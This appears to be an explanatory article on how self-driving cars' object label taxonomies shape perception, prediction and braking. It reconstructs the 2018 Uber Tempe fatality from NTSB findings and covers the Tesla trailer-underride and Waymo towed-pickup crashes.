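# Object categories chosen by designers and what self-driving cars fail to perceive

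## How a self-driving car uses object categories

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, from sensing the road to steering and braking. Most such systems sort the things around the car into categories such as car, pedestrian and bicycle, because the category helps predict what a thing will do next. A laser scanner can measure that something 40 metres ahead is 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, but whether it will stay put or walk into the road depends on what it is. Engineers choose the categories before the car goes into service, and some things on the road do not fit them. In the best-known case, a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road.

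### From sensor return to braking

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs about 19 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. That leaves 21 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the car starts to slow.

The sensors supply the raw material, and each kind has its own weakness. As Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, explain, cameras capture appearance but do not measure depth, while radar also measures speed, through the Doppler effect. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a cloud of three-dimensional points from the reflections. Detection software then looks for objects in these data. In most cases, Mao and colleagues write, it describes each object it finds as a box with a label:

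$$B = [x_c, y_c, z_c, l, w, h, \theta, \text{class}]$$

The first three numbers locate the centre of the box, the next three give its length, width and height, and θ is the direction it faces. A single neural network usually finds and classifies the object at the same time. The car then represents the pedestrian as these seven numbers and a category name.

A single box gives the pedestrian's position but not their speed. Tracking software links the box to those from earlier moments and gives them all one identity. It stores the past positions as the object's tracking history and uses them to estimate speed and direction. For example, a box whose centre has moved 15 centimetres towards the lane in a tenth of a second is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk. If the software loses the object and assigns it a new identity, the history starts again. Prediction software uses the track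 to forecast where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Planning software compares the forecast with the car's intended path, finds that the two meet, and calls for braking, which the control software carries out.

*To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement modular. Engineers like it because they can inspect and test what passes between the stages. But according to the same survey, detection errors spread into tracking and prediction, and useful context is lost at each boundary. A camera image may show that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, but the box has no field for that. The classification hand-off is the passing of a label from one component or moment to the next, with whatever information the software keeps, drops or assumes.

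Many newer systems learn some or all of these steps jointly. Stratil and colleagues describe designs that merge detection, tracking and prediction in one network, and "end-to-end" designs, which Wayve and NVIDIA have taken up, that go straight from sensor data to a planned path. An end-to-end system may produce no explicit labels. The stages are still useful for identifying where a category can affect how a car drives.

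### The label taxonomy and its three jobs

A label taxonomy is the fixed list of categories, with their definitions, that people use to label training data and that the software then uses. For example, Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses the twelve labels in *ObjectClassification*, a message format in the Robot Operating System (ROS), which is a set of open-source tools for connecting the parts of a robot's software. Eight labels name kinds of things: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian and animal. Three describe what an object means for the car: HAZARD for anything that can endanger automated driving, OVER_DRIVABLE for what the car can safely drive over, such as a leaf, and UNDER_DRIVABLE for what it can pass beneath, such as an overpass. The twelfth, UNKNOWN, is a residual class, the label for whatever fits no named category.

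Software teams write their own lists of object categories, and so do the companies and universities that publish driving datasets. In the forum thread *New perception architecture*, an Autoware developer argued that the project had to decide which objects to recognise before anyone designed the messages to carry them. Researchers often adopt the categories of a published dataset by default. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, observe that datasets in effect specify what perception software must do, although their taxonomies conflict with one another and have no clear connection to law or safety. The datasets that Mao and colleagues compared have between 3 and 37 classes.

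Mori and colleagues started from the law instead. They listed what the German road traffic code requires of a driver towards each kind of object, then merged the objects that call for the same behaviour. Further distinctions for the severity and likelihood of a collision brought the total to 49 categories. These matched the categories in existing datasets only to a limited extent, though they reflect one team's reading of one legal code.

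Whoever writes it, the list of categories determines what the software learns and how engineers score it. Annotators draw boxes around objects in recorded data and label each one, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles theirs. Public leaderboards then rank systems by how closely their output matches reference labels that the organisers keep secret, as *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) describes. An object outside the taxonomy has no reference label, so a system that misses it is not penalised, while a system that reports it may lose points for a false alarm. For objects inside the taxonomy, Mori and colleagues add, the common metrics require the right class but ignore how much a wrong one matters. Confusing a tree with a pole is probably harmless, but confusing a person with a pole may be fatal. Mistaking a child for a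 dog may also be worse than mistaking a dog for a child.

The software next uses the label to forecast how an object will move. According to the documentation for an older build of Autoware's *map_based_prediction*, cars, buses and trucks are forecast to follow the road, or to travel in a straight line if they are off the road or moving against the direction of their lane. People are forecast to move in a straight line except around a crosswalk. If a person is moving towards the crosswalk or has stopped near it, the software adds a path to the opposite side. If a person is standing still in the road, it adds two paths, one to each exit of the crosswalk. These end points are assigned goals, which are destinations or directions of travel that prediction software assumes for an object because of its label. If the label changes from pedestrian to car, the same box at the same speed gets a different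 forecast. How much prediction should differ by label is still a research question. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) examines it component by component for traffic in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians share the road closely.

Sometimes an object's label determines whether its path is predicted at all. Autoware also offers a learned predictor, called SIMPL, that publishes results only for labels on a configurable list. The default list includes vehicles, large vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not UNKNOWN, so by default SIMPL omits objects with that label from its output. Other parts of the car's software may still register such an object, because in the current Autoware design the points that make up obstacles also go to an occupancy map, which shows which parts of space are filled,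 regardless of what fills them.

Finally, the label limits how the car can respond. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* plans paths around stopped obstacles, and the user selects in a configuration file which classes it applies to. For every other class, the documented behaviour is "Never avoid it." The module also doesn't plan paths around pedestrians and bicycles within two metres of a crosswalk, because it treats them as crossing and the car should stop for them. A separate module, ROS's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module*, handles stopping. Its settings determine which types of object the car stops for, and unknown objects have their own limit on how far to the side of the car's path they can be and still trigger a stop. A label on the shared list has no effect in a module until someone writes a rule for it there, and this module gained support for the ANIMAL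 and HAZARD labels in June 2026.

### Why a classifier has no "none of these"

A closed-set classifier must give every input one of the labels it was trained on. The reason lies in its last step. For each of its K classes the network computes a score, z, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

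Every exponential is positive, and dividing each one by their sum makes the results add up to exactly 1. All of the probability therefore goes to the K classes, leaving none for any other kind of object.

Take a classifier with three classes, car, pedestrian and bicycle, and put an escaped ostrich in front of it. The training data contained no ostriches. The bird is upright and has two legs, so the network might produce scores like these:

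| Class | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.2% |
| Pedestrian | 4.0 | 54.60 | 84.4% |
| Bicycle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 11.4% |

When a classifier whose only categories are pedestrian, car and bicycle labels an animal "pedestrian, 84%", the figure is a score relative to the other two categories, not the probability that the animal is a pedestrian. Prediction software that relies on the label will then forecast a walking pace for an animal that can run at 70 km/h.

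Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so even if an unfamiliar object scores low in every category, the resulting percentages don't show it. For example, subtracting 10 from each score gives −9, −6 and −8 and divides every exponential by e^10. That factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result is still 84.4%.

A real network might instead give an ostrich nearly equal scores for every class, and a rule that rejects any label scoring below, say, 60% would then reject the result. The same rule would accept the label on the ostrich in the table. Adding "unknown" as a fourth class helps only to the extent that a new object resembles the examples annotators gave that label, because the network scores that class in the same way as the others. Some detectors score each class independently instead of using softmax, which allows all the scores to be low,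 but the detector then usually reports no object. None of these fixes is enough, so researchers work on open-set detection, the attempt to find objects of kinds absent from the training labels and mark them as unknown.

### Telling a gap from an error or a sensor limit

An ontology gap is a mismatch between the categories, relations and defaults built into a system and what the system encounters, which leaves it with no label that leads to a safe response. If a car labels an ostrich standing in its path as a pedestrian, and it stops for all pedestrians in its path, the response is safe and there is no gap, even though the label is wrong. There is a gap if the ostrich runs and the car forecasts its movement wrongly. Whether a gap exists therefore depends on the rules attached to the labels as well as on the list of labels.

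A thought experiment separates gaps in the category list from other failures. The test is whether the car would respond safely if the software had the best label on its list, along with a perfect position and speed. For a pedestrian whom the system missed in the dark, the answer is normally yes. The category exists and the rules behind it work, so the miss is an ordinary error on a known category. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a common version, in which a model identifies a pedestrian in one video frame and misses the same pedestrian in the next. The paper contrasts this with things that nobody trained the model to recognize, including pedestrians in a kind of clothing absent from the training data. By the test above, the clothing case is still an error on a known category, because the label "pedestrian" was adequate and only the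 training examples were missing.

A sensor limit occurs earlier, when the car records its surroundings. Mao and colleagues note that detection from camera images is much harder at night or in fog, and that distant objects return only a few lidar points. If the recorded data hold no usable trace of the pedestrian, no labelling scheme or amount of training will recover one. In practice, a miss in the dark can be either a sensor limit or an ordinary error, and the two are hard to tell apart. Replaying the recording helps, because if a person or a better network can find the pedestrian in it, the sensors captured enough information for detection.

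Madala and Do also describe a car whose lidar detects a pedestrian but whose camera software does not. The designers gave the camera priority, so the car ignores the pedestrian. This failure comes from how the system combines its sensors. Each kind of failure needs a different fix. More training data may correct an error, and better sensors or a lower speed may deal with a sensor limit, but none of these adds a category or a rule that the designers left out.

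### Forms that a gap can take

Gaps come in several forms, and one event can show more than one of them. An invented case for each:

- A missing category. A runaway shopping trolley rolls out of a sloping side street. The nearest label is bicycle, so the software forecasts a turn into the lane, and the trolley carries straight on across it.
- A residual class with an unsafe default. A mattress slides off a roof rack and tumbles along the road. The software labels it unknown and treats everything unknown as stationary, so the car steers into the space where the mattress is about to be. A cautious default is hard to choose, too: among their legal categories Mori and colleagues found only two cases in which one label could safely stand in for another.
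- A composite object. Two workers carry a ladder across the street. The detector reports two pedestrians four metres apart, and the planner finds a clear path between them. A person walking with a bicycle and a truck under tow belong here as well.
- A category tied to a place. The software gives pedestrians a crossing path only near a crosswalk, and a man runs across in the middle of the block to catch a bus. Maps can build in similar assumptions. In Autoware, a line marked as a guard rail, wall or fence means that nothing behind it can jump out into the road, which holds until somebody climbs over.
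- One object with two conflicting roles. A fire engine stands half across the lane with its hoses out. As a parked vehicle it is something to drive around, and as an emergency vehicle at work it is something to keep away from. The list of obstacle types in CommonRoad, a collection of test scenarios for motion planning, contains both "parkedVehicle" and "priorityVehicle", and this fire engine is both.
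- A missing category of event or road condition. Rain has filled an underpass to a depth of one metre. Every label in the taxonomy names an object, the water looks like flat and empty road, and the car drives in.

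## The Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She had stepped off the central median about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching in the right-hand lane at 72 km/h. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an automated driving system, and one employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the car hit her at 63 km/h. She died at the scene.

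Most public knowledge about the software comes from two documents by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. They are the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a technical study for the same investigation, the *Vehicle Automation Report*. They describe the software's design rules in enough detail for a reader to apply them to the logged events by hand.

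### Uber's design rules

The software combined data from lidar, radar and cameras and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It usually assigned the object a goal based on that label. For example, it gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of driving along that lane. It then used the goal and the object's tracking history to generate several possible paths.

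When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. If it had followed an object as a vehicle for three seconds and then relabelled it a bicycle, it started again with no past positions from which to measure the object's direction. Its forecast of the object's path then depended on whatever goal came with the new label.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it lay directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their measured velocity, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

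Uber had separate rules for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so it depends on how quickly the brakes come on. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the system gave no alert at this point. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres.

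If the danger remained after one second, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

These rules worked badly together. A situation counted as an emergency when the permitted braking could not prevent a collision. One second later the car would be closer and that braking even less adequate, unless the person had moved away or the alarm had been false. So if a real person stayed in the car's path, the rules led almost inevitably to the alert and the gentle slowdown.

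### From first detection to impact

The table follows the log in the NTSB report. The investigators gave the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds, and the others are calculated from the logged speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates a speed; no conflict with the car's path |
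| 5.2 | 100 m | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated as a new object, with no history and no goal |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Static | Label changes, so still no history |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label holds, and the goal supplies a direction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Each switch discards the history |
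| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Static | History discarded again |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No conflict with the car's path |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Emergency; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Alert sounds; gentle slowdown planned |

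The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. By the time of the alert, the car had already slowed from 72 to 65 km/h for a right turn at the next junction.

The table has no row in which the software predicted that Herzberg would cross the road. She was walking at right angles to the traffic, but the software alternated between predicting that she would stand still and that she would travel up the road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected an emergency because she was now in the car's lane, but it still predicted that she would move along that lane.

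At 5.6 seconds before impact, radar estimated her speed. But 0.4 seconds later, lidar registered her as an unknown object with no history, and the software could not determine her velocity. After that, the software kept changing her label before much history could build up.

Twice, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label lasted long enough for the forecast to use past positions. The usable history was 0.3 seconds the first time and 0.1 seconds the second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 centimetres in 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. Both times the forecast followed the lane. The NTSB does not give the software's weights for history and goals, so it is unclear whether a longer history would have outweighed the goal of travelling with the traffic.

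The effect of the "other" label is clearest in the plan made 1.5 seconds before impact. The software treated the object as static and partly in the lane, and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan led into the space she was about to enter. The plan stayed valid for two more data points and then failed.

One entry doesn't quite fit the rules. At 2.6 seconds the system changed the label to bicycle and forecast no movement, but at 1.2 seconds it assigned a goal immediately after the same kind of change. The NTSB notes that path prediction relied on many factors beyond those in its table, which may explain the difference.

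### Whether the car could have stopped

Uber's own limits permit a rough calculation of the last moment at which the car could have stopped. Take a speed of 20 m/s, a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³. Deceleration builds up for 7/5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time the car covers

$$d_1 = v_0 t_1 - \frac{j t_1^3}{6} = 20 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6} \approx 25.7 \text{ m}$$

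and its speed falls to

$$v_1 = v_0 - \frac{j t_1^2}{2} = 20 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^2}{2} = 15.1 \text{ m/s}$$

From there it brakes at the full 7 m/s² and covers

$$d_2 = \frac{v_1^2}{2a} = \frac{15.1^2}{14} \approx 16.3 \text{ m}$$

In total, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact it had roughly 50 metres left, 8 more than it needed. At 1.2 seconds it had 22 metres, about half of what it needed. The last chance for a full stop within the limits came about 2.2 seconds before impact.

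This is an illustration, not a reconstruction. It assumes that the brakes respond at once, the car is not already slowing, and the software needs no time to compute. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.4 seconds would use up the spare 8 metres.

By the same arithmetic, if the car had started braking within its limits 1.2 seconds before impact, without the one-second suppression, it would still have hit Herzberg at around 55 km/h instead of 63. The reduction would have been small mainly because the jerk limit would have kept the brakes from reaching even the permitted 7 m/s² in that time. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

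The car's brakes could do much more than the software allowed. Tempe police found that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². If it had reached that rate immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in just under 21 metres, barely short of the pedestrian. Brad Templeton's *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), a commentary on the preliminary findings, similarly found that hard braking at 1.3 seconds before impact would have stopped the car at about the point of contact. With the jerk limit in Uber's software in force, the car could not have stopped that quickly.

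The car did not have to stop completely to avoid hitting Herzberg. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed time to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to get clear. Walking that far takes about half a second. Mild braking of 2 m/s², starting 3.9 seconds before impact, would have delayed the car by a full second. An early forecast that she would cross, even an uncertain one, would have helped more than hard braking at the end.

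### The crosswalk and the missing label

Both NTSB documents state that the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Read literally, this means her location determined which labels were available. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* followed that reading, reporting that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

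Other passages in the same documents suggest that the software could label people away from crosswalks as pedestrians. It had a rule for forecasting such pedestrians' movement from their measured velocity, which would have had no use if it could never label them as pedestrians. The NTSB also writes in its analysis that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It attributes the missing pedestrian label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

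It is more likely that the crosswalk rule governed goals and that the sentence about the crosswalk confused a wrong label with a missing goal. The detailed descriptions of the design support this reading, and only a summary sentence contradicts it. A logged case in which the software correctly labelled someone crossing in the middle of a block would settle the question. Such recordings probably existed, since Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, but neither document includes one.

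The two readings imply different kinds of failure. If the software could apply the "pedestrian" label only at a crosswalk, the category depended on place and the software had no safe label for Herzberg. If it could apply the label elsewhere, "pedestrian" was the best label available, and using it steadily with an accurate velocity might have produced a forecast that she would cross. In that case, the wrong label was an ordinary classification error, which the rule about discarding history made far more dangerous.

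An ontology gap remains even on the milder reading. If a cyclist had ridden across the road at the same spot and been labelled correctly, the software would still have assigned the goal of travelling along the lane. The published rules gave bicycles no goal of crossing, so a safe forecast would have depended on the tracking history outweighing the assigned goal. The software treated an object labelled "other" as static, whatever its tracking history.

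The documents also don't explain why the label kept changing. The bicycle is a plausible cause, since a person walking beside one looks like neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. But the NTSB reports no test of this, such as running the classifier on a similar pedestrian without a bicycle.

### What Uber changed, and an earlier collision

Uber suspended road testing the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the one-second suppression in stages and then removed it. It also let the car brake in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact, and raised the jerk limit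 from 5 to 20 m/s³.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. That is encouraging for a car at 40 km/h, but it doesn't show that Uber could have safely removed the suppression in Tempe, where the car was travelling at 72 km/h and a needless emergency stop would have been more dangerous.

At the investigators' request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. At 4 seconds the car had about 76 metres left, well over the 42 metres it needed even under the old limits.

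The replay shows that the sensors had recorded enough to avoid the crash, which rules out a sensor limit as the explanation. It is weaker evidence for any single fix, because the September version contained other changes besides those listed and labelled Herzberg correctly at a distance where the old one had not. If that label then held, the rule about keeping an object's history after its label changes would not have been used. Testing that rule would require a replay that combined it with the old classifier, and neither NTSB document describes one. Nor do they specify whether an object labelled "other" from the start still counted as static, a problem similar to one Uber researchers later studied in work on unknown objects.

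The investigators also found that Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, an operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. In the other, the car hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into its path.

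The bollard collision may have been an early warning. The bollard was partly in the lane, as Herzberg was 1.5 seconds before impact, and it was bent, unlike the upright posts that a map or a set of training images would contain. The NTSB doesn't report how the system labeled the bollard or what path it predicted for it, so the collision may have had a quite different cause, such as a misjudged distance.

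### Rival accounts of the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole journey. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds.

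She gave investigators a different account, saying she had been attending to the tablet operators used to report events, but its data showed no interaction at that time. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a further dispute over a work channel on Slack. She said she had been told to monitor it continuously, while Uber said she was to do so only when not driving.

The official finding depends on what an attentive driver could have done. The investigators reasoned that such a driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact, but could still have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes from the time to impact. But a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The driver could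 therefore have waited about 2.7 seconds, or slightly less allowing for the time the brakes take to engage, and this extra time strengthens the official finding.

Marc Green accepts most of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. In *Death By Uber 4*, he points out that the investigators themselves described people as very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and that the operator had driven this route 73 times. He suggests that "probable cause" is a technical term for the last event before a crash, but that it still implies blame. He also objects that the official list of contributing factors leaves out the driving software, and argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too.

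He is right about the wording of the list. It includes Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. But the NTSB's findings do include the software, as a limitation whose risk Uber failed to manage. The agency also states that it does not assign fault or blame.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) raise a concern like Green's in *What's my role?*, which analyses the Tempe crash. They use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for outputs of a system that somebody else created. That is a fair concern about responsibility, but somebody watching the road would probably have braked in time.

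A second explanation for the crash is Uber's safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from inside the cars. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* quotes the NTSB's chair, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

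Macrae bases this account on 48 public documents and press reports. He describes a "failure cascade" in which wrong labels prevented a correct forecast, the lack of a correct forecast prevented early braking, and the emergency rules then prevented late braking. He also calls the loss of history after a label change "hazard masking", because the design kept the evidence of danger from reaching the part of the software that needed it.

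This account explains why so many protections were missing at once. It also fits the NTSB report, which describes how Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers, while its software had no goal for a jaywalker. People in the company knew about the hazard, but no one had turned that knowledge into a rule in the software. However, "safety culture" is too broad an explanation for an engineer to know which rule to change.

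Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Uber's own software could still brake in an emergency, subject to the one-second delay and the limits described above. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a legal study, merges the decision to switch off Volvo's system with the decision to limit Uber's own. It states that the car did not brake because Uber had disabled its driving system's emergency braking to minimise clashes with human intervention.

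Volvo's system might well have saved Herzberg. The company simulated 20 variations of her walk. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 km/h. But Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The system's pedestrian function also had a rated limit of 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. Independent support comes from a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, in which a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

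Volvo's system detected vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, a list of labels not much richer than Uber's. If that system could have prevented the crash, a short list was not enough to cause it.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) offers a different technical explanation, in which the sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was there and the car did not resolve the conflict in time. The log only partly supports this. Radar and lidar produced different labels at the start, but every later change in the table is from one lidar-based label to another. Most of the disagreement was between labels assigned at successive moments, and the software could not carry evidence from one moment to the next.

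The remaining possible causes are the labels and the hand-off between them. The system had a suitable category for Herzberg, so a missing category is a poor explanation. Its default assumption that "other" objects were static did harm 1.5 seconds before impact, when it led the system to plan to steer into her path. Discarding her tracking history when the label changed did harm for longer. Between 5.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact, the system repeatedly lost the information that something was moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. With that information, the label would hardly have mattered.

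These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Any one of an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or a correct forecast at 2.6 seconds would probably have prevented the death, and the absence of one does not excuse the absence of the others. The hand-off, together with the goals attached to the labels, best explains why the car did not respond to Herzberg for four seconds. The suppressed braking matters only for the last 1.2 seconds, when Uber's limits allowed little improvement.

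### What a single investigated crash can establish

The log is detailed enough for investigators to show, from a single crash, how a particular set of rules, given a particular sequence of labels, led the car to drive into a person its sensors had detected. Engineers at other companies can check whether similar software discards history in the same way. Structured procedures can also test written rules of this kind without waiting for a crash.

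Uber supplied the data and the playback, and employees of Uber and Volvo were in the group that worked on the automation study. This is normal practice, since nobody else could have decoded the logs. The NTSB checked the vehicle's motion against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed, but it had no comparable second source for the labels and predicted paths.

The larger unknown is how often the same rules did no harm, because a crash investigation begins with a failure. The software may have relabelled pedestrians on hundreds of earlier trips, with operators braking or the pedestrians getting clear in time, or the long run of label changes in Tempe may have been rare. *Fast or Accurate?* warns that the case will not generalise to all accidents involving automated cars, and Macrae calls his own framework provisional, partly because it rests on a single case. Uber could have searched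 the recordings from its roughly 50,000 earlier runs of the route for people whose labels changed as they crossed, but neither NTSB document reports such a count.

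## Crashes in which an object or event did not fit the categories

The Tempe investigators had a log of the software's labels and forecasts. Most later failures of this kind left less public evidence, often little more than a recall report. Manufacturers file these reports under Part 573 of US vehicle safety rules to describe a defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The word "recall" is a little misleading for robotaxis, because the company owns the cars and has often updated their software before filing. The reports are a few pages long, and manufacturers tend to leave the field for the cause blank, but the reports can describe exactly the situation in which the software failed.

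### The side of a trailer

The plainest official statement that something lay outside a system's categories concerns a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 119 km/h. The car hit the side of the semitrailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The car was running Autopilot, a simpler system than an automated driving system. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed but relied on the driver to watch the road.

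Tesla designed the emergency braking to recognise slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The regulator's closing report, NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), explains that the camera was limited in this way because its processor classified targets using a large dataset of images of vehicles from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset, and the radar was designed on the assumption that a vehicle would be moving in the same direction as the car.

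With adaptive cruise control on, as it was that day, the car could still brake for an object in its path that the camera detected but could not identify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it also makes the car miss more obstacles. Suppose each sensor alone would detect 90 per cent of such obstacles and raise a false alarm once in 100 opportunities, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would raise a false alarm once in 10,000 opportunities, but they would detect only 81 per cent of the obstacles.

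The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the trailer, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. A missing category could explain this, but so could a sensor limit that kept the fallback from working. The stored camera images came from an unrelated event, so nobody could use them to review the car's approach and determine which explanation was right.

None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed its emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA therefore found no defect. The NTSB was more critical because Tesla did not enforce the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it was designed to work. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access roads, where traffic does not normally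 cross, but the car let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

Drivers were supposed to handle whatever the system could not recognise. NHTSA's reconstruction found that this driver could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds, but he took no action. In the 37 minutes Autopilot was active during the trip, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on the automation. In 2019 another Tesla drove under a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB again cited overreliance, along with Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system.

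### Vehicles in two parts

Driverless cars have no human backup behind the wheel, and the software in the newer cases had far more categories. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the truck was driving straight in a shared centre turn lane, while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came up behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

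Both collisions with the towed pickup happened at low relative speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car had riders and nobody was hurt. The company attributes the collisions to its software wrongly predicting how the pickup would move, because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned well to one side, which kept it at an angle to the truck.

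Waymo does not specify the wrong forecast, but two are plausible, and either would have cleared the lane. If the software expected a towed vehicle to follow the one in front, it would have moved the pickup left into the turn lane. If it expected a vehicle to move along its own long axis, the result would have been similar, because that axis pointed from the travel lane towards the tow truck. For example, a pickup moving at 10 metres per second and angled 15 degrees to the road would, on that assumption, shift sideways by

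$$10 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 2.6 \text{ metres per second}$$

and be out of the way in about a second. The real pickup slid along at the same angle and stayed where it was in the lane.

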